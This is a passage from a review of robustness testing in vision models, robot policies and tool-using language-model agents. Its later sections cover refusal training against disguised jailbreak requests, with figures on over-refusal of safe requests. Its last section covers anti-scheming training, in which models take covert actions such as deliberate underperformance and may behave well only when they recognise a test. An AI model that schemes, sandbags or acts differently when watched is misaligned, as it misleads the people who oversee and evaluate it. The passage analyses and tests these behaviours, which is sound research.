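The results from Gao and colleagues are good evidence that a short round of fine-tuning on one corruption fixes mainly that corruption. They seem closer to the pessimism of 2018 than to the later finding that noise training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on defocus blur by 8 points. But they don't show that longer training with stronger noise would fail to transfer in a vision transformer. Gao and colleagues made ten passes through 10,000 photographs, or 100,000 examples at most, while Rusak and colleagues made at least 30 passes through more than a million. The strongest noise was also only about half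 as strong, at 0.26 instead of 0.5. Gao and colleagues tested only one copy of the model per setting, and with 1,000 photographs they could have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare each photograph with its blurred version. The two versions' features were about as similar after fine-tuning as before, but the fine-tuned model reached the right class at an earlier layer. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed how the model uses its existing features more than it changed the features themselves, which would be consistent with the lack of transfer.

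The fine-tuning experiment on LAION-C showed that a large model can also learn much stranger distortions when it trains on them directly. Li and colleagues suspect that their model relied on cues that people would not use. They ran the experiment only to check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, and don't recommend such training for general robustness.

Vision models pretrained on a huge scale are still vulnerable to ordinary image corruptions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, using nine common edits, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness. These models turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use. The edits changed the embeddings and lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them. Liu and colleagues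 report that their fine-tuning method makes the embeddings more stable without making them less useful.

Models can rank differently on computer-made and natural shifts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers that were fine-tuned, trained from scratch or distilled, meaning trained to imitate another network. On ImageNet-C, the fine-tuned network (75.5%) and the one trained from scratch (72.2%) both beat the distilled networks (about 71%). On the renditions in ImageNet-R, however, the distilled networks beat the fine-tuned ones with all three seeds. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues found in 2020 but adds little evidence, because the ImageNet-C comparison includes only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch.

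Two older conclusions need revising. Taori and colleagues found that more varied training data brought only small gains on natural shifts. CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained networks is far larger, though part of it comes from training data that resemble the tests. The finding that people handle nearly every unfamiliar distortion better than networks do no longer holds for the best models, which match or beat the best person on most of the distortions in LAION-C.

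Large pretrained models also create a risk that hardly existed when networks started from ImageNet, which is that fine-tuning can destroy robustness the model already had. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes a remedy from earlier work on CLIP, which mixes the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

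Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Intermediate values gave a good compromise between accuracy on the fine-tuning task and accuracy under shift. α has to be chosen using validation data, not the stress test.

The same risk matters when judging training on a chosen shift. Suppose a pretrained model scores 70% on an unseen shift. After fine-tuning, a control copy trained on clear photographs scores 60% on that shift, and a copy trained on blurred photographs scores 64%. The copy trained on blur beats the control by 4 points but is 6 points worse than the original model. Experimenters who fine-tune a large pretrained model should therefore also test it before fine-tuning.

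## Results for control policies and robots

Training on varied conditions has helped game-playing agents and robots much as it has helped image classifiers. Policies usually cope well with new conditions drawn from the same source as their training conditions. There is less evidence about conditions from other sources, and on one large robot benchmark, performance was still by far the worst under the type of shift missing from the training data.

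### New levels from the same generator

If an agent trains and tests on the same game level, researchers can't tell whether a high score comes from skill or memory. CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), avoids this problem by generating its levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A number determines each level, so researchers can choose exactly how many levels an agent trains on and test it on others.

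Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some of this gap remained even with 16,000. They did best when every training episode used a new level.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Its generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual test, in which agents train on only the first 200 levels of each game and are then tested on the full range of levels.

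A good score on the test levels shows that the agent has done more than memorize the training levels. But both sets come from the same generator, so this is the weakest of the five types of held-out test, in which only the items are new. For example, every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right. An agent that runs right and avoids obstacles would score as well as one that looks for the coin, however many new levels the generator produced.

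### Inside and outside the training range

Simulators often describe an environment with a few numbers, such as mass and friction, which makes it easier to say how much a test differs from training. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes interpolation, where the test parameters are similar to those in training, from extrapolation, where they are different. If training draws friction from 0.8 to 1.2 times its nominal value, a test at 1.07 times the nominal value is interpolation, even if training never used that exact value, and a test at 1.5 times is extrapolation.

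The main finding of "Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2018) was that ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms generalised better than methods designed to improve generalisation. DomainBed produced a similar result for image classifiers two years later.

In a small drone experiment, *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) trained two policies in a simulator to balance an upside-down pendulum on a four-rotor drone. One policy trained with fixed parameters. For the other, the simulator changed the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times every ten episodes, multiplying each by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Over 1,000 episodes with randomised parameters, the fixed-parameter policy earned an average reward of 440 and the randomised policy earned 643.

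The paper gives no separate range for the test, so the test parameters probably varied by up to 10%, as in training. If so, the test measures only interpolation. It supports using the randomised policy on a drone whose mass is within 10% of the design, but not on one whose load makes it 30% heavier.

Even within that range, it's hard to say how much of the lead comes from robustness. The fixed-parameter policy averaged 428 during training and 440 in the randomised test, so it shows no gap for randomisation to close. The randomised policy rose from 398 to 643 even though its parameters varied in both cases, possibly because agents usually try random actions while they learn, which lowers their training rewards. If so, training rewards are a poor guide to nominal performance. Testing both finished policies with fixed parameters would measure it directly.

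The 203-point lead has a standard error of only about 9 points, so luck in the choice of test episodes can't explain it. The paper doesn't report how many seeds this experiment used. In a simpler hovering task from the same paper, the final reward varied between seeds by about 7%. The lead would still be convincing with that much variation, but rewards may well vary more between seeds in the pendulum-balancing task.

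Haridevan and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation and flew it on a real quadrotor, which stayed within about 20 cm of its intended path on average. The flights don't show whether randomisation helped, because this policy had a different task and the team did not fly versions trained with and without randomisation.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

The best-known real-world test of domain randomisation is OpenAI's robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube. Akkaya and colleagues trained its policies entirely in simulation, using the automatically widening ranges described earlier. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts on easier scrambles and 20% on the hardest.

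No simulator setting exactly reproduces a real hand, so the hand is a new source and a harder test than new game levels or new draws of a drone's mass. But the rates come from only ten trials, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The 2019 result is best read as a demonstration that such transfer was possible at all.

### Ten robot policies under seven shifts

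Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, several of them succeed more than 95% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models under seven types of shift. These are the success rates for one of the strongest, OpenVLA-OFT, and the averages over all ten:

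| Shift | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 90.6% |
| Camera | Position, angle or distance of the outside camera | 59.7% | 28.5% |
| Robot start | Initial pose of the arm | 37.2% | 30.5% |
| Noise | Blur, fog and similar image faults | 76.7% | 50.8% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 85.8% | 61.0% |
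| Language | Rewording of the instruction | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| Background | Textures of the room and table | 92.4% | 67.5% |

Shifts in the camera or the robot's starting state reduced performance the most. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that a scene's geometry matters more than its appearance.

OpenVLA-OFT's 59.7% success rate under camera shifts also depends heavily on a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the benchmark does not shift. A version of the model without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. The wrist view also helps with lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with a black image, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both views black, success fell almost to zero.

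The layout score combines two changes, adding objects to the table and moving the target object. For five of the models, the added objects lowered success only slightly. Moving the target lowered it much more, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where to reach.

The researchers also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of shifts, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two shifts caused losses independently, the expected success rate would be

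s₁ · s₂ / s₀

where s₀ is the nominal success rate and s₁ and s₂ are the rates under each shift alone. In this experiment the model succeeded in 57.3% of trials with a moved camera and 85.8% with a new background. With 97.1% as the nominal rate, the formula predicts 50.6% for both together, and the actual rate was 37.7%. All 15 pairs came out below the prediction, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount. Combined shifts are therefore worse than single ones suggest, but the extra loss never exceeded 13 points. That is far milder than the near-total collapse in LIBERO-Pro2.0, where some of the combined tasks may have been impossible.

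### A small gap from ignored instructions

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 15.6 points, although some of the new wordings were obscure, such as one that replaced "plate" with a description of a flat surface for holding food. The model may have understood the new wording, relied on a few keywords, or mostly ignored the instruction. Fei and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model relied on keywords, because the rewording often removed them.

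OpenVLA-OFT was tested with a blank instruction to check whether it used the instruction at all. On the LIBERO tasks that involve picking out objects, it did about as well as it had with the instruction. Its success rate dropped substantially only on the long, multi-step tasks.

A blank instruction has no correct response, so the researchers also tested instructions that named a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

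The language gap was small on these tasks because the model ignored language, but it didn't ignore language everywhere. On the finished benchmark, it succeeded in 99.0% of reworded object tasks but only 53.2% of reworded tasks from the group that tests whether a policy pursues the stated goal. Averaging the groups hides both that the model ignored some instructions and that it had difficulty with new wording.

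A small gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the policy depends on the input that changed. Experimenters can easily check for this dependence by changing the input in a way that changes the correct action, then seeing whether the policy's action changes to match.

### Training on more than 20,000 varied trajectories

Fei and colleagues then trained on the shifts by fine-tuning an OpenVLA-OFT model for 100,000 steps on more than 20,000 successful trajectories (recordings of what the robot saw and did during a task). The table compares the result with the paper's baseline, OpenVLA-OFT_m, a version trained on all the standard LIBERO tasks together.

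| Test shift | Occurs in the new training data | Baseline | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% | 37.2 |
| Noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% | 10.7 |
| Layout | Extra objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% | 8.9 |
| Robot start | No | 21.7% | 30.3% | 8.6 |
| Language | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% | 4.8 |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% | 2.9 |
| Light | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% | 2.2 |

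The paper describes these gains as robustness to a wide range of unseen variations, but its appendix shows that the policy saw most of the shift types during training. The same automated program generated the training and test scenes, with different settings. Training cameras stood 5° away from test cameras, and the distractor objects, textures, lighting, noise settings and wordings also differed. The 92.8% under camera shifts is therefore good evidence that the policy handles new viewpoints of the kind the program produces, but much weaker evidence that it handles other kinds of change.

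Robot-start shifts are the only type missing entirely from the new data, and whether the results show a gain on them depends on the baseline. The ordinary OpenVLA-OFT already scored 31.9% on these shifts, slightly more than the 30.3% after training. The gain under camera shifts is about the same against either baseline.

How the researchers made the data helps explain the pattern. They replayed the recorded actions from ordinary LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. This works when the right movement stays the same, as after a change of camera or lighting, but it works poorly when the target has moved, because the replayed movement reaches for the old place. The researchers therefore left out changes that move the target, and the same difficulty probably explains the missing data on robot starting positions. Their training could teach the policy to make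 the same movement when the scene looked different, but it offered few examples of when to move differently.

The experiment also lacks a matched control, which matters mainly for the smallest gains. The paper reports no nominal score for the trained model, so the model's robustness gap is unknown.

The finished benchmark is also hard partly by design, like ImageNet-A. The researchers generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of their models solved, leaving 10,030.

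*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing nominal score for a similar kind of training on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. This benchmark has two-armed tasks in clean and randomised scenes. A simple policy trained only on clean scenes succeeded in 50.3% of clean tests. When trained on both kinds of scene, it succeeded in 88.2% of clean tests and 88.3% of randomised ones. Adding randomised scenes didn't harm nominal performance here, but the comparison doesn't show that randomisation caused the 38-point gain, because the combined training set may have been larger.

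### Models trained only on standard LIBERO data

Two newer policies got higher overall scores on LIBERO-Plus without training on its shifts. *TBD-VLA* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2026) introduces a policy that generates its actions in short blocks. The policy was pretrained on about 160,000 demonstrations from five types of robot, then fine-tuned on standard LIBERO data. *One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes π0.5, an existing pretrained policy, on LIBERO. Its method, OVOA-VLA, teaches the policy to describe each movement from the viewpoint of every camera as well as from the robot's base.

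| Policy | Trained on LIBERO-Plus shifts | Camera | Robot start | All seven shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT trained by Fei and colleagues | Yes | 92.8% | 30.3% | 79.5% |
| TBD-VLA without robot pretraining | No | 29.4% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| TBD-VLA | No | 87.8% | 60.4% | 83.5% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned by Liu and colleagues | No | 66.2% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| OVOA-VLA | No | 75.4% | 88.4% | 88.1% |

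Training directly on camera shifts still gave the best camera score, but TBD-VLA with broad pretraining did nearly as well. Its success under camera shifts was 58 points higher than that of the version without pretraining. The pretraining data came from many laboratories and included different camera views, so moved cameras were probably not new to the policy. The version without pretraining also had much less training overall, which makes it an imperfect control.

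Pretraining didn't help with robot-start shifts, where success was slightly higher without it. The version without pretraining still succeeded twice as often as the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on varied scenes, so something about the policy's design or fine-tuning must matter more than pretraining for these shifts. OVOA-VLA beat π0.5 by 21 points under the same shifts, although both started from the same pretrained model, which also suggests that design matters.

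There are two reasons to be cautious about that lead. Liu and colleagues measured 92.6% for their π0.5 baseline on ordinary LIBERO tasks, while Lee and colleagues list 96.9% for π0.5, and a weaker baseline would exaggerate the benefit of the new design. OVOA-VLA's training also included some augmentation, so a few of the shifts may have partly resembled its training data.

Both teams tested their policies on real robots, where camera changes caused larger losses than the simulated scores suggest. TBD-VLA succeeded in 87% of ordinary trials over three tasks and 52% with a different outside camera. The average hides an extreme split between the tasks:

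| Task | Usual camera | Different camera |
|---|---|---|
| Put bread in a toaster | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Put toys in a basket | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Transfer liquid with a dropper | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the liquid task requires more precise vision and that the pretraining data contained few tasks like it. A policy's robustness to the same camera move can therefore depend on the task.

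Liu and colleagues moved the outside camera or changed the arm's starting pose in three real-world tasks. OVOA-VLA succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and π0.5 in 17. Chance variation between trials alone can't explain a difference this large, but the comparison covers only one trained policy of each kind. OVOA-VLA failed in 42% of these trials despite scoring 88.1% on the simulated benchmark.

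## Results for language models, with one claim checked in full

Domain randomisation has spread from robots to language-model agents, where developers vary the user's wording and the list of tools instead of friction and lighting. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested it on agents that answer requests by calling software tools. They report that training on three groups of altered conditions closed about 27% of the gap on a fourth group left out of training. Their paper gives enough detail to check this claim at every step of the procedure set out at the start.

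The benchmark has 199 clean tasks from five older collections. In each one, the agent gets a request and a list of tools, and a fixed program checks whether it calls the right tool with the right details. The researchers apply 22 shift types to these tasks:

| Group | Shift types | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | Typing errors, or a reworded request or tool description |
| Competing tools | 6 | Extra tools with the same name as the right one or a similar function |
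| Misleading descriptions | 6 | Names and descriptions that mislead about a tool's cost or speed |
| Tool failures | 6 | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout |

After a tool failure, the agent gets another turn and scores only if it makes the correct call then.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 3,905 examples altered in the ways that the first three groups describe. Tool failures happen while an agent is running, so this fixed training data could not include them. The control is a public version of the same model that another team had trained on clean examples. These are the accuracies:

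| Test conditions | Before tool training | Control (clean training) | Shift-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Wording | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Competing tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading descriptions | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Tool failures | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

On tool failures, the gap is 0.315 for the control and 0.231 for the shift-trained agent. The closure is (0.315 − 0.231) / 0.315, or 27%, so the arithmetic is right.

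### Are the stress conditions sound?

Every type of tool failure is applied to the same 199 tasks, so each task with a failure has a matching version without one. Each type also corresponds to a problem that users of real agent software have reported.

Authentication errors are a doubtful test. An agent that receives an "invalid or expired credentials" error might sensibly report it to the user, but the benchmark gives credit only for repeating the call. Without this failure type, the closure would be 29%, so the claim doesn't depend on it.

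More seriously, the items with misleading descriptions change the correct answer, so they don't meet the definition of stress conditions. One task asks for the capital of Brazil, and the correct tool is "country_info.capital". The stressed version adds a tool called "cou_info.cap" and counts only that one as correct, although the request hasn't changed and the original tool is still on the list. An agent that calls the original tool has arguably done nothing wrong. Two of the six shift types use abbreviated names like this, and none of the 21 models tested exceeded 22% on either.

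The published accuracies are consistent with 144 tests for each of these two types and 102 for each of the other four. Excluding the two types raises accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 27.5% for the control and from 31.2% to 44.1% for the shift-trained agent. Without these faulty items, training therefore appears to help more and the robustness gap appears smaller.

### What the 27% measures

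Training closes 27% of the gap measured as an absolute or relative drop and 28% measured in log-odds, so the choice of measure hardly matters here. The claim about nominal performance is less certain. Of 199 clean tasks, the shift-trained agent solved 128 and the control solved 127. Zhou and colleagues rightly call these results indistinguishable, but they set no acceptable loss δ in advance, and this many tasks can't rule out a slight loss. If the agents' outcomes differ on a tenth of the clean tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from about −4 to +5 percentage points.

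A bigger problem is that the model's gap was only 0.237 before any tool training. Clean training widened it to 0.315, and with shift training it was 0.231. After tool failures, the shift-trained agent's accuracy is 8.9 points higher than that of the clean-trained control. But clean training had lowered this accuracy by 4.8 points, so more than half of the lead only makes up for that loss, and the improvement on the original model is 4.1 points. The paper gives no significance test for this improvement, and 199 tasks are too few to skip one.

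Clean training had a similar effect on two other small models:

| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after clean training | Accuracy after tool failures, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8%, 62.8% | 34.3%, 33.2% | 0.174, 0.296 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3%, 70.4% | 36.8%, 32.5% | 0.205, 0.379 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8%, 63.8% | 37.1%, 32.3% | 0.237, 0.315 |

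All three models got better at clean tasks and slightly worse at recovering from errors. Llama's decline in recovery could easily be due to chance, but the other two models declined as well. A version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by copying clean examples, instead of by reinforcement learning, recovered only 2% of the time. A plausible reason is that clean examples never show an agent what to do after a correct call fails.

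Training on altered examples worked better than training on clean ones, the comparison the researchers set out to test, but on tool failures it was only slightly better than no tool training.

Before tool training, the model with the smallest gap on tool failures, out of 21, was again a weak one, Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy under those failures was only 34.3%. Qwen3-14B had a larger gap, 0.250, but the highest accuracy, 49.8%.

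There is no clear trend line for measuring effective robustness. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy after tool failures is only about 0.3 across the 18 models left after excluding the copying version and the two trained on altered examples. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. Qwen3-32B's gap was 0.377, compared with 0.293 for Qwen3-8B.

### How well the control matches

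The control comes from Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, who designed a reward for learning to use tools. An agent gets 1 point for putting its output in the required format and between −3 and 3 points for the call itself:

R = 6 · (points earned / points possible) − 3

The points cover the tool's name, the names of its parameters and their values. Suppose the correct call has one tool and two parameters. An agent can then earn up to 4 points, one for the tool, one for the parameter names and one for each value. An agent that gets one value wrong earns 3 points, so its reward for the call is 1.5. If it makes no call, the reward is −3. As in NoisyAgent, training reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average.

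Zhou and colleagues kept the starting model, the code and the reward, and replaced 4,000 clean examples with 3,905 altered ones. The control is close to matched, but they downloaded it already trained instead of training it themselves, so equipment, software versions or the choice of checkpoint (a saved stage of training) could account for some of the difference in results. The paper also reports three passes through the 3,905 examples in batches of 64, which would take about 183 updates, but it gives the number of updates as 153.

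Retraining the control would settle the matter, and one run took only about nine hours on two workstation graphics cards. Until someone does that, this step counts as only a partial pass.

### Were tool failures really unseen?

Neither the training data nor the 79 examples used to choose a checkpoint contained tool failures, so tool failures are a new family of shifts and a demanding test. The training and test tasks also come from different collections. The researchers report that the two sets share no ID numbers, but this is weak evidence that the tasks differ, because different collections would normally use different numbers even for similar tasks. The researchers compared the wording of the test tasks with one another, but comparing the test tasks with the training tasks would be more useful.

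Exposure during pretraining is harder to rule out, because web pages about programming often include timeouts and server errors, and the original model already recovered 37.1% of the time. The accurate label is therefore "not seen in fine-tuning, but possibly seen in pretraining".

A second experiment tests transfer to misleading descriptions instead. The team trained one agent on wording changes and competing tools only, and another on all three groups, with the same number of examples and updates:

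| Training | Accuracy on misleading descriptions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control (clean) | 18.8% | 0.450 |
| Wording and competing tools | 23.0% | 0.388 |
| Wording, competing tools and misleading descriptions | 30.3% | 0.345 |

Training on other shifts raised accuracy by 4.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8), and including the tested group in training added another 7.3. Transfer from other shifts therefore accounted for a little over a third of the total gain. Clean training had already raised accuracy on these items from 16.2% to 18.8%, so this time the gain did not come from reversing a loss from clean training.

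The gaps make the transfer look better than it was. Adding each gap to the accuracy under shifted conditions gives the clean accuracy, which was 63.8% for the control and 61.8% for the agent trained on the other two groups. About a third of the reduction in that agent's gap therefore comes from its lower accuracy on clean tasks. The groups are also related, since competing tools and misleading descriptions both add a tool the agent must avoid choosing.

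### Why training might help with failures it never included

It is odd that six types of competing tools in the training data produced almost no gain on competing tools, while tool failures, which were absent, produced 8.9 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on difficult inputs made the agent more persistent, so that it retries after an error instead of giving up. They sorted the failed attempts by type, and the remaining counts follow from their figures:

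| Response after a tool failure | Control | Shift-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |
| Total | 1,194 | 1,194 |

The control made another call 68% of the time and the shift-trained agent 80% of the time. The shift-trained agent's calls were also correct slightly more often, 52% of the time instead of 47%. If the number of calls had risen but their accuracy had not, there would have been about 66 more successes. The actual increase was 106, so the additional calls can explain roughly three fifths of the gain and better accuracy the rest.

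These counts fit the proposed explanation, but also a general tendency to call a tool whatever happens. In real use, a model with that tendency could send the same payment twice after a timeout. Tests where the right response is to stop or ask the user could distinguish persistence from this tendency.

The gains also differ by type of error:

| Error | Before tool training | Control | Shift-trained agent |
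|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Too many requests | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Invalid credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unreadable response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Response in the wrong structure | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

Clean training made the model worse at handling timeouts and excess requests, and shift training only recovered that loss. The clearest improvements over the original model were for server errors and responses in the wrong structure.

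### Training runs and test items

The paper's appendix on computing lists one training run for each agent. The reported intervals come from resampling test items, which the paper calls the only source of variation because the agents' answers involve no randomness. That is true for comparing the two trained agents, but comparing the training methods also requires accounting for variation between training runs. If accuracy after tool failures varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of more than about 3 points, a difference of 8.9 points between single runs could be due to chance.

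The team also trained an agent on roughly half clean and half altered examples. It scored 42.6% after tool failures and had a gap of 0.232, almost the same as the agent trained only on altered examples. This offers some reassurance, because two separate runs with altered data beat the control by a similar amount, but a single control run that did poorly by chance could explain both leads.

The same agent's results also cast doubt on the paper's claim that robustness rises with the share of altered examples. The claim holds for misleading descriptions but not for tool failures. For wording changes, the half-clean agent had a larger gap (0.049) than the control (0.020).

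The intervals are also too narrow. The shift-trained agent's accuracy over all altered tests is given as 46.3% ± 1.6 points, the width one would expect from 3,522 independent tests. But the tests are altered versions of only 199 tasks, so they aren't independent. Resampling whole tasks, with all their versions, would fix this without running new tests.

So far, the result supports a claim only about these particular agents, not about the method. Three runs of each method would take about 56 hours on the same two graphics cards.

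### One benchmark and one model size

The 199 tasks come from five collections, but the paper reports closure only for the pooled set. API-Bank and ToolEyes supply 125 of the tasks, so the result could depend mainly on those two. Separate results for each collection would show at least roughly how much the gain varies.

All the tasks are also short, so the results don't cover long jobs, in which an early failure can spoil later steps. In each task, the agent makes a call, the call fails once, and the agent tries again. When the researchers let the same timeout recur up to three times, the control's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They don't report this test for the shift-trained agent, although it would be the most direct test of persistence.

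The team trained only a 3-billion-parameter model, and a larger model may already retry without special training or may gain more from it. The strongest closed model in the comparison, o4-mini, is no longer close to the state of the art. The available evidence supports the claim that one 3-billion-parameter agent trained on altered examples recovered from a single tool failure in 41% of tests, compared with 32% for a public agent trained on clean examples and 37% for the original model. The broader claim, that this kind of training makes agents robust to failures they haven't encountered, needs evidence from more runs, other benchmarks and other model sizes.

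### Refusal training and unseen attacks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to disguise those requests. The disguise is a stress condition because the model should still refuse. New disguises keep appearing, so protection against the ones in the training data is not enough. Filters that screen prompts have the same problem, as shown by the classifiers that did much worse on datasets left out of their training.

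If every oddly worded request in the training data is harmful, a model can learn a spurious correlation and refuse requests for their odd wording. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, tried to prevent this by putting 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of altered form, so that form alone would not indicate whether to refuse. They also trained the model to restate the request in plain form before responding to it.

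They built two methods on these data. WIFA-Boost puts safety first. It trains on the full set, then continues with the harmful examples and the harmless requests in their plain form. The other method, A-GCRT, is meant to avoid needless refusals, and minimises

L = L_SFT + λ · (L_var + γ · L_anchor)

Here L_SFT is the ordinary training loss, and λ and γ weight the other two terms. Both terms use a score s, which is positive when the model leans towards refusing and negative when it leans towards answering. L_var is the variance of s across different forms of one request. L_anchor penalizes an average score that has the wrong sign or is too close to zero.

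Suppose three forms of a harmless request score −4, −1 and 2, and the target for harmless requests is −5 or below. The variance of the scores is 6. Their average is −1, which is 4 above the target's upper limit, so the anchor penalty is 4. Training then pushes all three scores down and towards one another.

The researchers tested both methods on 15 families of attack that were absent from training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, and the change in how often each model wrongly refused difficult but safe requests from a benchmark called OR-Bench:

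| Model | Attacks succeeding: original | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT | Change in wrong refusals: WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 9.5% | 16.8% | +30.3 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 2.2% | 2.9% | +33.4 | +8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.5% | 17.4% | 17.5% | +20.8 | +12.4 |

The average attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and to 12.4% with A-GCRT. These are large gains on attack families absent from training, and they appear in all three models. However, some of the attacks may resemble the seven training forms.

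The drawback under nominal conditions is that models wrongly refuse more safe requests. After WIFA-Boost, Qwen refused 56.0% of the difficult safe requests in OR-Bench, up from 25.7%. The effect would be smaller in everyday use, because OR-Bench collects safe requests that are likely to trigger refusals. On a different set of safe requests, wrong refusals rose from 10.7% to 20.9%. A-GCRT led to fewer wrong refusals than WIFA-Boost, and for Llama it led to far fewer while giving nearly the same protection.

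The main results on unseen attacks compare the trained models only with the originals, so they don't show how much ordinary refusal training would have achieved. A separate test on altered versions of harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark gives some idea. The original Qwen model refused 22.1% of these requests. Ordinary refusal training raised this to 36.0% and WIFA-Boost to 63.7%, so about a third of WIFA-Boost's gain could have come from refusal training of any kind. Ordinary refusal training also had a worse side effect, making the model refuse 78.9% of the difficult safe requests.

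Wu and colleagues also tested which parts of the data mattered. Training on the harmful examples alone gave 38.7% on the same test. Adding harmless requests in the altered forms raised this to 43.6%, and also having the model restate the plain request raised it to 63.6%. The combination did much better than either change alone, which supports their account of why the training transfers.

Fixed attacks can also understate the risk from an attacker who adapts. The researchers ran two automated searches for prompts that worked against each trained model. The searches succeeded 8.9% and 12.7% of the time against WIFA-Boost, close to its result for the 15 families of fixed attacks. Against A-GCRT they succeeded about 21% to 22% of the time, well above its 12.4% for the same families. A-GCRT wrongly refuses fewer requests, but it gives up more protection in exchange than the fixed attacks suggest.

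### When a model recognises the test

All these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is least safe when testing for deception, because a model that schemes, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks somebody is checking.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

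The reduction on held-out tests is very large, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers also found evidence that this belief itself reduces covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it explains part of the improvement.

A simple formula shows how this can mislead. Let r be the share of test cases that a model recognises as tests, and let c₁ and c₀ be its rates of covert action in the cases it does and doesn't recognise. The measured rate is

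c = r · c₁ + (1 − r) · c₀

A control model might have rates of 2% when it recognises the test and 16% when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of the cases, the measured rate is 13.2%. If training leaves both rates unchanged but makes the model recognise 80% of the cases, the measured rate falls to 4.8%, although the model would behave as before in real use.

The robustness gap can also hide the problem. A developer might compare a test with obvious monitoring to one where monitoring appears to be off. If the model recognises both as tests, it will behave well in both and the gap will be close to zero. This comparison does not measure the gap that matters, which is between tests and real use.

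The same formula limits how much of o3's reduction recognition could explain. With a measured rate of 0.4%, c₀ can be at most 0.4% / (1 − r). If the trained model recognised half of the test cases, its rate in the others was at most 0.8%, and if it recognised 90%, at most 4%. To keep a rate of 13% in unrecognised cases, it would have had to recognise about 97% of all cases. Recognition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction within these tests. But real use may involve temptations that the tests don't include, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

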